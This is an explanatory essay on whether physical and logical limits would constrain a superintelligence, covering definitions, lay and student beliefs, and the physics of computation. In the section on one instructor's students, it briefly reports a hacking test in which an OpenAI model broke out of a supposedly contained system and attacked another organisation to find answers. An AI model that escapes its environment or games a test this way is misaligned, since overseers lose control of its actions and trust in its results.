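# Would natural law limit a superintelligence? Students' intuitions and the debate over limits on intelligence

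## The claim and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is a system far more capable than people, including large groups of experts, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Researchers use the word for a possible future stage of artificial intelligence (AI), and arguments about the benefits and dangers of that stage depend partly on what such a system could do. Many newcomers answer that nature would limit it. However intelligent the system, it could not create energy from nothing or send a signal faster than light. The same people may then treat human-made systems as a separate category, which covers the things people design or maintain, from machines and software to markets, laws and institutions.

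The intuition is that natural law would limit a superintelligence but human-made systems are a different matter. This can be read in two ways.

On one reading, the exception means that natural limits do not apply inside human-made systems. A superintelligence could not travel faster than light, but it would meet no natural limit in a stock market or a computer network. On the other reading, the laws of nature would hold a superintelligence back, but statutes, passwords and company policies would not, because people made them and a clever enough system could get round them.

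A person can believe that human-made systems are exempt from natural limits without believing that those systems would fail to restrain a superintelligence, and vice versa. A lawyer may assume that finance has no natural limits and still trust courts and contracts to restrain a superintelligence. An engineer may think that software runs into physical limits like everything else and still expect a superintelligence to get past any software lock. The first belief is about how far physics and logic extend, while the second is about security and politics, so evidence about physics does little to settle it.

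Both readings assume that nature binds a superintelligence, and few people dispute that part. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the usual argument. A superintelligence may understand physics better than people do, but it very likely won't overturn the laws they already know, so it too must obey the conservation of energy. The post adds that a superintelligence that wanted to affect the world would need an energy industry, with equipment for extracting energy from natural sources. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of an exemption, because power stations are human-made systems and the conservation of energy applies to all of them.

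### Laws of nature, rules and "natural law"

A law of nature is a regularity that everything physical obeys and nobody can break, such as the conservation of energy. A rule is a norm that people set and can break or repeal, such as a statute or a company policy. English uses "law" for both. *Laws of Nature*, a philosophy course text from the London School of Economics, traces the comparison to the seventeenth century, when Thomas Hobbes explained decent behaviour by the laws that governments impose and scientists began to talk of laws that constrain all natural phenomena. The chemist Robert Boyle was among the first to notice how poorly the two match. Social laws constrain people because people decide to follow them, but a leaf does not decide to fall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law*, legal positivists hold that a community's legal norms are determined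 entirely by its members' beliefs, desires and conduct. On this view, a change in people's beliefs could change the law, but it would not change the charge of an electron.

A statement can be true everywhere and always without being a law of nature. The course text borrows an example from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Suppose that no lump of gold or uranium-235 heavier than six tons has ever existed. For gold, this is an accident, since somebody with enough money could cast a bigger lump. But uranium-235 undergoes a nuclear fission reaction above roughly 56 kilograms, so the absence of a six-ton lump is not accidental.

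Human projects differ in the same way, since some merely fail while others are doomed. *Laws of Nature* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with flight. Tinkerers failed for centuries to build a heavier-than-air flying machine before the Wright brothers succeeded. Anyone who tries to push an object with mass past the speed of light, however, is doomed. The things people have never managed presumably include projects of both sorts, and a superintelligence would be certain to fail only at the doomed ones.

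Philosophers disagree about why an attempt to break a law of nature always fails. Necessitarians hold that laws of nature govern the world, so that some events could not happen. Regularity theorists hold that the laws only describe what does happen, everywhere and at all times. This disagreement matters little to the debate about superintelligence, because both sides accept that an event inconsistent with a law of nature never occurs, no matter who tries to bring it about.

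In ethics and legal theory, "natural law" has a meaning unrelated to limits on machines. It is the doctrine of an objective moral order, in which moral standards derive from the nature of human beings and of the world. *Natural Law* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the term does not refer to the laws that science aims to describe. The central figure in the tradition is the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics* (2002) sets out two of his theses: the precepts of natural law bind all human beings by nature, and all human beings can know them. People still act against these precepts. Aquinas thought lying was always wrong, for example, yet people lie. A precept therefore differs from a law of nature, which nobody can break, and from a rule, which a legislature can repeal. People have long confused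 the senses of the term. In *Laws and Morals*, Hart recalls John Stuart Mill's charge that Montesquieu did so when he asked why stars and animals obey the law of their nature while man falls into sin.

The debate about limits on superintelligence concerns physical and other natural constraints, namely energy, time, matter and information, as well as the logical limits on any reasoner. Whether a superintelligence would recognise or care about a moral order is a separate question.

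### How capable a superintelligence would be

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) gave an early and influential definition of superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in nearly every area, from social skills and general wisdom to creative work in science. His definition excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no single person can, but he argues that they are not intellects and that they perform much worse than one brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

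*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report published in June 2026 and since revised, sets a higher bar. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as intelligent as a median human, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. As a rough benchmark, an ASI would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 so that they cannot win by first building an ASI and handing it the problem. Systems that are superhuman in only one field, such as the Go program AlphaGo, do not qualify, but a collective of millions of copies of one AI could.

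The significance of a limit depends on whether superintelligence is defined relative to the best individual or the best collective. Ten thousand coordinated experts already do far better than any one of them on many problems, so a limit well above the best individual may be only a little above the best collective. The definition at the start of this section follows the DeepMind standard.

### Six kinds of limit

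Genewein and colleagues insist that an ASI would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and they sort the limits on it into six kinds.

| Kind of limit | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light, which caps how fast information travels; Landauer's principle, on the energy needed to erase information; Bremermann's limit, on the speed of computation; the Bekenstein bound, on how much information a finite space with finite energy can contain |
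| Real time | Processes that no computer can simulate precisely enough, such as the weather, living organisms, economies and societies, so that experiments on them must run at the world's own pace |
| Physical manipulation | Arrangements of matter that are logically possible but physically out of reach with finite space or energy; the time, energy and materials that any construction takes |
| Ignorance and control | Incomplete knowledge and measurements of finite precision, which restrict both prediction and control |
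| Complexity | Problems whose solution takes more computation than any practical machine could supply |
| Logic | Questions that no procedure can settle, as Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the halting problem show |

Not all six are laws of nature in the strict sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a law of nature as a factual truth about this universe, but the theorems in the last two rows are mathematical truths that would hold even in a universe with different physics. The newcomer's phrase "limited by nature" is therefore a little too narrow. Many of the results in the complexity row are also worst-case bounds, which are proved for the hardest instances of a problem. Genewein and colleagues point out that approximate solutions often perform well in practice with far less computation than these bounds suggest.

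The row on real time is relevant to the idea that human-made systems are exempt, because it lists economies and societies alongside the weather and living organisms. An AI studying how a new tax changes people's behaviour might have to wait for them to respond, much as it would have to wait for a crop to grow.

It is hard to tell from the limits in the table whether an ASI could perform a particular feat. Genewein and colleagues give the examples of "curing" ageing, simulating a full human brain, and restoring the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times. Physical limits cap quantities such as energy, speed and information. To prove that nobody can cure ageing, someone would have to show that every possible cure needs more of some such quantity than the limits allow, and nobody knows how much a cure needs. Conservation of energy does not rule out a cure in principle, because a living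 body takes in energy from outside and already uses some of it for repair. The need to run experiments in real time could delay a cure by years, but it would not make one impossible.

### Ceilings and headroom

Limits are easier to discuss precisely one task at a time. The ceiling on a task is the best performance any system could reach, however intelligent. Headroom is the distance between the best human performance and that ceiling. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out that headroom can be small for two different reasons.

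A task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly. A careful player never loses at noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful ten-year-old. If it distracted or bribed the child, it would be performing a different task, with a different ceiling. The game is a human-made system, but its ceiling is as firm as any in physics because it follows logically from the rules.

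A task may instead be so hard that the ceiling itself is low, as with long-range weather forecasting. Weather is chaotic, which means that small errors in measuring its starting state grow exponentially with time. Each tenfold improvement in those measurements therefore adds roughly the same amount of time to the forecast, and some uncertainty at the atomic scale would remain even with ideal instruments. Heninger and Johnson put the useful range of the large atmospheric simulations at about ten days; beyond that, guesses based on a location's historical records did better. People are bad at forecasting the weather on a given day next season, and a superintelligence probably would be too. But the low ceiling applies only to that exact task. The statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable when its particular movements are not, and Heninger and Johnson allow that a superintelligence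 could be better at finding them.

For this argument, Heninger and Johnson assume a superintelligence with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large amounts of computing power and memory, subject only to the laws of physics. This system is far stronger than those Bostrom or the DeepMind researchers describe, so any limit that applies to it also applies to every weaker system. They also say that many tasks undoubtedly leave ample room to outperform humans. AlphaGo showed that Go was one of them by beating the best professionals.

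### Existence, distance and relevance

Arguments about limits often mix three questions: whether a limit exists, how far above human ability it lies, and whether it affects anything that people fear or hope for. An exchange on an online forum shows how the first two get mixed. *What are the limits of superintelligence?* goes through limits from logic, computation and physics, and concludes that an AI improving itself would find the work extremely laborious, though it would still go faster than human researchers. A commenter replied that the post had argued fairly convincingly that limits exist, but had given no strong argument about how far or how fast such an AI could go. The commenter is right that showing a limit exists does not show how high it is. The post's most relevant point about speed is that somebody must manufacture new chips and plug them in, a practical bottleneck that would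 slow progress even if the ultimate limits of physics were very remote.

In the talk *Superintelligence*, Idle Words, a critic of the alarm about AI, says the case for alarm assumes, among other things, that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AIs count, and they note that the fundamental limits may be well above the practical ones.

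Whether a limit matters depends on what one fears or hopes a superintelligence will do. The speed of light is as firm a limit as physics offers, but a signal at that speed could circle the Earth in under a seventh of a second, so this limit does not ease the worry that an AI might act before officials can respond. A strict limit on predicting human behaviour would matter much more, because people are easier to manipulate when their reactions can be foreseen. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable even to a superintelligence. If they are right, precise, long-term control over an individual would be harder, though an AI might still persuade many people some of the time, as advertisers do without predicting anyone in detail.

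## What students and other non-specialists believe

No one appears to have published a study on whether people think the laws of nature would limit a superintelligence, or whether they see human-made systems as an exception. Such a study would need to ask at least whether natural limits apply inside human-made systems and whether rules would hold a superintelligence back. Until one exists, the evidence has to come from related research on AI, on children's ideas of what is possible, and on religious belief.

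### Whether AI seems to follow the laws of nature

The closest evidence comes from psychologists who study religion. In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) compared 68 countries and 110 American metropolitan areas, and found that religion had declined faster where industrial robots were more common or spreading faster. They suggest one possible reason is that people have long turned to gods with problems beyond human ability, and AI may make more of those problems look solvable. To explore this idea, they asked two groups of people about AI and the laws of nature.

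The first group was 76 business executives at a day-long seminar on AI. The researchers randomly assigned them to answer a questionnaire at the start or end of the day. Those who answered at the end agreed more strongly that AI and robotics allow humans to "break" the laws of nature, by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. They also agreed more strongly that AI lets humans do things they could never do before. On a third item, about AI giving humans "superhuman" abilities, the difference was smaller and could plausibly have been due to chance.

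If anything, this result goes against the newcomer's intuition that nature would limit a superintelligence, since a day of learning about AI made the laws of nature seem less binding. But the sample was small, and because the questionnaire put "break" in quotation marks, some executives may have read it as a figure of speech, as when people say that an aeroplane defies gravity. The item also concerned what present technology does for humans, not what a system more capable than humans could do.

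The second group was much larger, with 1,371 people. In an experiment, Jackson and colleagues had about half of them read three short paragraphs about advances in AI, while the rest read about advances in other sciences. The two sets of paragraphs covered the same fields and were similar in length. On language, for example, one half read about ChatGPT and the other about a finding that Broca's area, a brain region central to speech, also handles sign language. Participants then rated how far each advance was an example of "discovering laws of nature" and of "applying laws of nature", again on seven-point scales.

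Participants found the two sets of advances about equally impressive, but they rated AI 1.56 points lower than science for association with the laws of nature. They also reported religious conviction 0.71 points lower after reading about AI than after reading about science. This gap was 1.05 points among religious participants and 0.19 among the rest. In the researchers' statistical model, the weaker association with the laws of nature accounted for the whole effect on religious conviction.

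Jackson and colleagues concede that being associated with laws of nature is different from being constrained by them. They chose the milder wording because a question that led people to think of AI as God-like could have influenced the answers about religion. That choice seriously weakens the study as evidence in the debate about superintelligence. ChatGPT is a product, unlike the sign-language study, which is plainly a discovery about nature, so an engineer who knows that every computer chip obeys the laws of physics could still disagree that ChatGPT is an example of discovering a law of nature.

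A smaller study by the same team suggests that many people did answer this way. In it, 498 religious people rated several fields on the same two items. AI and robotics together scored between 1.15 and 1.38 points below biology, chemistry and medicine, but only 0.2 points below mathematics. Presumably few of these people think mathematicians can break the laws of nature, so a low score probably means, at least in part, that a field does not seem to be about nature. People seem to put AI in a different category from the natural sciences, but these ratings give little reason to think they believe AI is exempt from physics.

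### One instructor's students

A more detailed account of student opinion comes from an instructor at an American public university who posts on the online forum LessWrong as dvd. It covers courses on global politics in the spring and summer of 2026, and a day-long workshop for a student organisation. Every student in the courses submitted written answers before class and could then join a discussion. Most had no technical background, but they had done readings on AI risk and had nearly finished a project with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The account is one teacher's synthesis, without counts of how many students held each view, and dvd warns that the teaching probably influenced what they said.

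The students agreed most clearly that AI has no desires of its own and probably never could. In their view, ChatGPT does nothing until somebody types a prompt, then does what the prompt asks. They thought it could not scheme because it has no goals of its own, and that it would stop if people told it to. The class also discussed the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips ends up taking the iron from people's blood to make more. The students replied that a highly capable system would understand that nobody had asked for that.

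The students remained confident when they heard an apparent counterexample. dvd told the summer class about a hacking test in which an OpenAI model got out of a supposedly self-contained system and attacked another organisation, where it expected to find the answers. The students were unimpressed because, they said, the model had only done the hacking OpenAI told it to do.

The students' reasons for thinking that AI will not go "rogue" were based partly on what they took AI to be and partly on human control, not on laws of nature. They expected highly capable AI to stay in the hands of a few governments and large companies, under procedures like those for dangerous weapons. They were therefore more confident that rules would hold a superintelligence back than the newcomer who thinks a clever enough system could get round them. But they did not trust the people in charge, and many expected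 employers to replace them with AI even where it did the work badly.

In a reply to a reader, dvd added that many students, like many people, assume there are objective standards of right and wrong that a sufficiently intelligent AI would know and follow. This is weaker evidence than the rest of the account, because dvd was guessing how the students would answer a question they had never discussed. If the guess is right, some students believe in a kind of natural limit on superintelligence, but one closer to natural law in ethics than to a law of physics. They would also be assuming that a mind intelligent enough to know what is right would do it, which goes further than Aquinas, who knew that people break precepts they are able to know.

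One commenter on the post, who had also taught undergraduates about AI that year, thought the view that AI has no desires was fairly common. Another, who graduated in June 2026 and mostly knew computer science students and people worried about AI risk, had not come across it among classmates.

### What surveys have asked

Surveys of students have larger samples, but they have asked about other things. In April 2024, Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues invited every Harvard undergraduate to take the survey reported in *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024). Of the 326 responses, they kept the 273 that passed a reading check. About 40% of these students expected AI to be more capable than humans "in almost all regards" within 30 years. Among the 98 who had taken a class on AI, about half did.

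The survey had no question about natural limits. Students who expected AI to overtake people within 30 years evidently did not think nature would stop it at the human level. But the other 60% did not necessarily think nature would stop it, since they include students who had no opinion and perhaps some who expected AI to overtake people later.

In the 2024 survey, 85% of the Harvard students said that recent improvement in AI had surprised them. Two years later, dvd found students who had no sense of rapid progress and thought of chatbots as a mature technology that would change slowly, like the iPhone. These were different students at a different university, so the contrast does not establish a trend. One explanation dvd gives is that the chatbots of 2023 could already do most of what these students wanted. Someone with that experience might well expect AI to be close to its limits without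 having thought about physics.

First impressions can also change quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey taken at a Harvard event in March 2026 about a book, co-written by Soares, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. Eighty-nine people, only four of them undergraduates, answered the same questions before and after the event, which lasted about an hour. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them.

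These people had chosen to attend, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, so their estimates are a poor guide to what the public thinks. The change among newcomers is more informative, because if an hour of argument can change their estimates of risk this much, their first answers about natural limits may be just as easy to change. The survey doesn't measure how much people trust human rules to restrain AI, because Kestin and Soares told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention".

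### How people separate physical laws from social rules

Newcomers who treat human-made systems as a separate case may be drawing on a distinction that people start to learn in early childhood. Children seem to understand that people can repeal some rules before they fully accept that people can break them.

Preschool children already believe that people in authority can change conventions but not moral rules. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* reviews research showing that they think it is fine to call a teacher by first name if the teacher agrees. Yet even three-year-olds say that hitting is wrong when a teacher allows it, and they give reasons such as "because it hurts".

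Young children often deny that people can break a rule. Pabla, Shtulman and Friedman (2025), in *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality*, asked 159 Canadian children aged four to seven about ordinary events, such as riding a bike, improbable ones, such as having a pet peacock, and immoral ones, such as cheating in a game. One group judged whether somebody could do these things in real life, and the other judged whether anybody ever had. In both groups, four-year-olds mostly answered no for the immoral acts, although they had very likely seen such acts themselves. Children older than about six and a quarter mostly answered yes. In a second experiment, 61 children aged five to seven heard that somebody claimed to have done each thing. The children split roughly evenly over whether the claims about immoral acts could be true.

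Culture may affect how long this lasts. Pabla and colleagues describe an earlier study of children aged 4 to 11 in the United States and Nepal. Older American children accepted that a person who normally follows social rules could choose to break them, but Nepalese children of all ages often denied it.

Even adults do not always distinguish the two ideas. In other experiments that Pabla and colleagues review, adults who had to answer quickly were more likely to call immoral actions impossible. Adults asked to think carefully still called them impossible more than a quarter of the time. The wording may partly explain these answers, because "could" and "can't" sometimes refer to permission. A person who says that an AI "can't" empty a bank account may mean that the bank's software would stop it, or only that the law forbids it.

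This research helps explain one reading of the newcomer's exception better than the other. Most adults have learned that people break rules, so it is natural for them to suppose that a superintelligence could too. The research does not explain why anyone would think that natural limits stop applying inside a market or a computer network. The children judged what people, not machines, could do, and many human-made systems, such as bridges, do not depend on social rules to work.

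### How people think about all-powerful beings

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so people get their ideas about it from other people, as they do with gods. *Theories of God*, a study of religious thinking, points out that most people learn about supernatural beings from their culture's art, literature and conversation because they cannot observe these beings directly.

Some accounts of AI borrow openly from religion. *Blessed by the algorithm*, a study of how people talk about AI online, discusses the scholar Robert Geraci's suggestion that AI can take the place of a single god in visions of the apocalypse. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, and the scholars thought that most positive stories about AI either were too optimistic or gave it "magical qualities". These interviews only give experts' opinions about stories,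 and people can enjoy a story about magic without believing it.

*Dimensional Structure of and Variation in Anthropomorphic Concepts of God* describes adults who say that God knows everything but implicitly picture a being with human limitations. If people think about AI in the same way, somebody could agree that a superintelligence would outperform thousands of experts and still underestimate it by imagining a clever person who can attend to only one thing at a time. Somebody who took the magical stories literally would overestimate it, and might forget that it needs electricity.

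The comparison with gods is imperfect because many believers think that God made the laws of nature or can suspend them, whereas a superintelligence would have to obey them. Even in religion, it is often unclear what people mean by unlimited power. *Embodying the avatar of an omnipotent agent* cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 86% of those who believed in the God of the Bible thought that he was omnipotent, but calls omnipotence a wide and vague concept, since it can cover anything from immortality to performing an infinite number of tasks. Someone who calls a superintelligence "all-powerful" may mean only that nobody could switch it off, which would not break any law of physics.

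## What physics allows a computer to do

A superintelligence would have to run on something physical, whether silicon chips, living tissue or a technology that nobody has invented. Physicists would call that thing a computer, meaning an object that holds information and changes it step by step. They have worked out limits on how little energy a computer can use, how fast it can run and how much it can remember. These limits don't depend on how the computer is built, so they apply to brains as well as machines. Whether they matter to the debate about superintelligence depends on how far they lie beyond the brain's own performance.

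### The cost of erasing a bit

A bit is a unit of information with two possible values, 0 and 1. In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit always gives off heat. His example is a particle that can rest in either of two dips separated by a hump. The left dip stands for 0 and the right dip for 1. Someone who knows that the particle is on the left can push it over the hump and recover the energy as it rolls down the other side, so the move uses no energy overall.

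Erasing is harder, because it means setting the bit to 1 whatever it was before. A computer does this with the same push every time, without checking the bit first. Without friction, no single push could bring the particle to rest on the right from both starting points. Frictionless motion can also run backwards, so the reversed push would have to send a particle from one resting place to two different destinations, which is impossible. The machine therefore needs friction, which produces heat.

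The minimum heat for each bit erased is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 K, a warm room, this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) describes an experiment that confirmed the principle with a one-bit memory much like Landauer's example. The average heat fell to the minimum only in the limit of very slow erasure, so faster erasure releases more heat. Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, put the energy use of modern computers at about a billion times the minimum. The exact ratio depends on the chip and on what counts as an operation.

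### Computing without erasing

Landauer's minimum energy applies only to operations that lose information, and some operations lose none. Flipping a bit can in principle use no energy, because a second flip restores the original value. The AND operation, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, does lose information, because three different pairs of inputs give 0.

A reversible computer keeps enough information to run every step backwards. Landauer considered such a machine in 1961 but doubted that it would be useful, since it would clutter its memory with intermediate results. Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, showed how to clear these results. The machine works out the answer, copies it into blank memory, and runs the whole computation backwards until the record of its steps is blank again. Random data can't be cleared without dissipating energy, but this record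 can, because the machine produced it from the input by known steps. Landauer, in *Information is Physical*, later took the view that no step in a computer unavoidably dissipates energy.

So Landauer's bound does not limit how much computing can be done with a joule of energy. In practice, a reversible computer would still have to erase some information. Noise flips bits at random, and Lloyd points out in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that removing each of these errors takes at least kT ln 2 of energy. A mind that observes the world would also have to deal with new data. It did not compute what its cameras see, so it cannot clear that data by running a computation backwards, and must either store it or use energy to erase it.

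Another objection is that a device that wastes almost no energy generally has to run slowly, and Bennett's method also roughly doubles the number of steps. Engineers have built reversible circuits that waste considerably less energy than ordinary ones, according to Lloyd, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues expect practical machines always to waste some energy. A superintelligence might accept the slower speed if it had plenty of time and little energy, but it might prefer to waste energy if it had to respond quickly.

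### How fast a computer can run

Energy also limits a computer's speed. In quantum mechanics, an object needs time to change into a state that a measurement could reliably distinguish from its current one. Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that this takes at least h/4E, where h is Planck's constant and E is the object's average energy above the lowest it can have. An object can therefore switch back and forth between two states at most 4E/h times a second, and it can run through a long series of different states only half as fast. For a long computation, each extra joule allows at most about 3 × 10³³ more operations a second.

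Splitting the work among many processors does not raise the total number of operations a computer can perform per second. If a computer divides its energy evenly among a thousand logic gates, the devices that perform single operations, each gate can run only a thousandth as fast as one gate with all the energy.

An older cap, Bremermann's limit, combines Einstein's E = mc² with the uncertainty principle. It allows c²/h, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second, for each kilogram of computer, and cryptographers can use it to judge how long a key must be to defeat a search of every possible key. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) describes the derivation as largely disputed, and Lloyd reports the complaint that it misinterprets the uncertainty principle. But the Margolus-Levitin bound is only four times as high for the same mass, so the choice of derivation hardly affects how far the cap lies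 above human ability.

A more serious objection concerns what counts as an operation. The Margolus-Levitin proof limits the rate of changes between fully distinguishable states. Jordan (2017) showed in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* that not every step of a computation needs such a change, contrary to what many writers assume. In his design, the state of a quantum computer spreads over many successive steps at once and moves through them like a long wave. The timing of any single step is very uncertain, but the timings are correlated, so the steps stay in order. The machine passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, however many steps it performs. As the computation gets longer, the number of steps per second per unit of energy grows without limit.

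Jordan concludes that proving a cap on computing speed requires further assumptions, such as limits on how densely a computer can pack information and how fast signals can travel. Both limits appear to exist, so there is presumably some cap. But the formula 2E/πħ is a proven limit on only one kind of change, and a rough guide to computing speed in general.

### How much a computer can remember

The Bekenstein bound limits the information in a region of space. For an object with total energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R, the entropy is at most 2πER/ħc, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. Entropy measures how many different internal arrangements the object could have, and dividing it by ln 2 converts it into bits.

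In *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, the physicist Jacob Bekenstein explains that the bound came from a thought experiment about black holes. Somebody lowers an object to the edge of a black hole and drops it in with as little energy as possible. The black hole's entropy rises by an amount that depends on the energy it receives. If the object held more entropy than the bound allows, total entropy would fall, violating the second law of thermodynamics.

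The bound assumes a complete, isolated object whose own gravity is weak. Bekenstein answers several supposed counterexamples by showing that they leave out part of the energy. In one, light fills a sphere divided by many thin conducting shells. Adding shells increases the number of possible arrangements but not the energy of the light. But the shells have mass, and the bound holds easily once Bekenstein includes it.

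Bekenstein saw no remaining controversy about the bound for objects of this kind, but others are more cautious about what it means. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, accept that physicists have proved a precise version, which concerns how well anyone can tell a region containing matter from empty space. They say that the popular version, a general limit on the information in matter, "remains folklore rather than established fact". They also found that the bound does not limit an unusual kind of quantum information, the zero-bit, unless both the sender and the receiver have limited space and energy. *Bounding relative entropy for non-unitary excitations in quantum field theory* (2026) still describes Bekenstein's original claim as a conjecture.

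These doubts matter less because the bound is loose. Under the formula, a kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere could hold about 10⁴² bits, a hundred billion times the capacity Lloyd calculated for the same mass and volume by counting the possible states of light.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd, an engineer at MIT, asked what the laws of physics would allow a laptop-sized computer to do. He gave it a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, and assumed that it could use all of its mass as energy. By E = mc², that is about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Putting this into 2E/πħ gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

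To estimate the maximum memory, Lloyd imagined all of this energy, E, as light filling the litre, because this gives a good estimate of the maximum entropy. The light would have a temperature T of 5.9 × 10⁸ K. Its entropy is 4E/3T, or about 2 × 10⁸ joules per kelvin, and dividing by k ln 2 converts this to about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

The computer would be so hot that Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion, and no known material could contain it, let alone control it during a calculation. The computer could remove errors only by radiating them away through its surface, and it would overheat if more than about one operation in ten billion went wrong. Even at that error rate, it would have to take in and give off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. Energy equivalent to its entire mass would pass through it in less than a nanosecond.

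Lloyd also considered a kilogram of matter kept in its ordinary form. It has about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and if each stored one bit and changed it using the forces between nuclei and electrons, the kilogram could perform around 10⁴⁰ operations a second. This would not require an explosion, but nobody knows how to build it either. Getting data in and out would also be a problem. Reading even 10²³ bits of memory through one channel at 10¹² bits a second would take thousands of years.

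Existing electronics are very far from either figure. One reason, according to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025), is that each logic gate moves millions of electrons where a single particle could do the job. At the end of his published article, in a passage Clark (2000) quoted on a mailing list, Lloyd put the gap between the computers of the time and the one-kilogram machine at 40 orders of magnitude. Moore's law, the trend for computing power to double about every two years, would close it in 250 years. Lloyd thought it highly unlikely that the trend would last that long, and called it a law of human ingenuity, not of nature.

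### Comparing the bounds with the brain

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. At 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, that is enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

Nobody can measure the brain's computation directly, and published estimates differ by many factors of ten. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software. Carlsmith thought a computer was unlikely to need more than 10²¹. The best AI chips of 2026 perform very roughly 10¹² to 10¹³ low-precision arithmetic operations per joule, so on the brain's 20 watts they would perform between 2 × 10¹³ and 2 × 10¹⁴ a second. If 10¹⁵ is right, the brain is between 5 and 50 times as efficient as these chips. If the true figure is a hundred times lower, the chips are already more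 efficient than the brain.

The figure of 7 × 10²¹ is a number of bit erasures and 10¹⁵ is a number of arithmetic operations, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that physics leaves room for a machine seven million times as efficient as the brain. Multiplying two numbers takes hundreds or thousands of logic gates in an ordinary chip, and many of those gates discard information. If each arithmetic operation erased 1,000 bits, 20 watts would power at most 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 7,000 times the 10¹⁵ estimate. A reversible circuit could do the same arithmetic with far fewer erasures, perhaps almost none, and then this calculation would set no useful limit. Carlsmith was also estimating what a computer would need to match the brain, not counting operations in the brain's cells.

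The comparison suggests that a conventional computer could in principle be thousands of times as efficient as the brain, unless the brain does far more computing than the central estimate implies. It cannot show exactly how far the brain is from the physical limits.

### Large computers and slow signals

A larger computer can exceed the limits on what a single kilogram of matter can compute, but signals take longer to cross it, because none can travel faster than light. The table below gives the time light takes to cross computers of different sizes, and the number of steps a processor running at a billion steps a second would complete in that time.

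| Width of the computer | Time for light to cross | Steps completed while waiting |
|---|---|---|
| A brain (15 cm) | 0.5 billionths of a second | Less than 1 |
| A large data centre (1 km) | 3.3 millionths of a second | 3,300 |
| The Earth (12,700 km) | 0.04 seconds | 42 million |
| The Earth's orbit (300 million km) | 17 minutes | 1 trillion |

The last row corresponds to a "Dyson Brain", an imagined computer built around a star. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (Scharf and Witkowski, 2023) mentions it as an extreme case in which the speed of light could delay communication. Its parts could think quickly on their own, but a decision that required all of them to exchange information would take at least half an hour. It might behave more like a group of separate minds sending each other messages than like one mind.

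Delay is a much weaker constraint on anything smaller. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at around 100 metres a second, so a signal takes at least about a millisecond to cross a brain. Light travels 450 kilometres in 1.5 milliseconds. Signals could cross a computer the size of a small country as quickly as they cross a brain, at least if they travelled at close to the speed of light.

The delay also matters only for some kinds of work. Checking a billion candidate drug molecules divides into separate jobs, so the processors hardly need to exchange data. A long calculation in which every step depends on the last is better done in a small space. In Lloyd's one-litre computer, each bit could flip about ten billion times while a signal crossed the box. Compressing the computer would shorten the delay, and Lloyd considered the extreme case, a one-kilogram black hole, in which flipping a bit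 takes about as long as sending a signal around the hole. But such a black hole would hold only about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits and evaporate in roughly 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, and physicists do not know whether anyone could use it to compute.

### From computation to intelligence

Physics limits computation, and some people infer from this that it limits intelligence to about the human level. To support that conclusion, they would have to show either that the brain is already close to the physical limits on computation or that computing beyond the brain's level adds little to intelligence.

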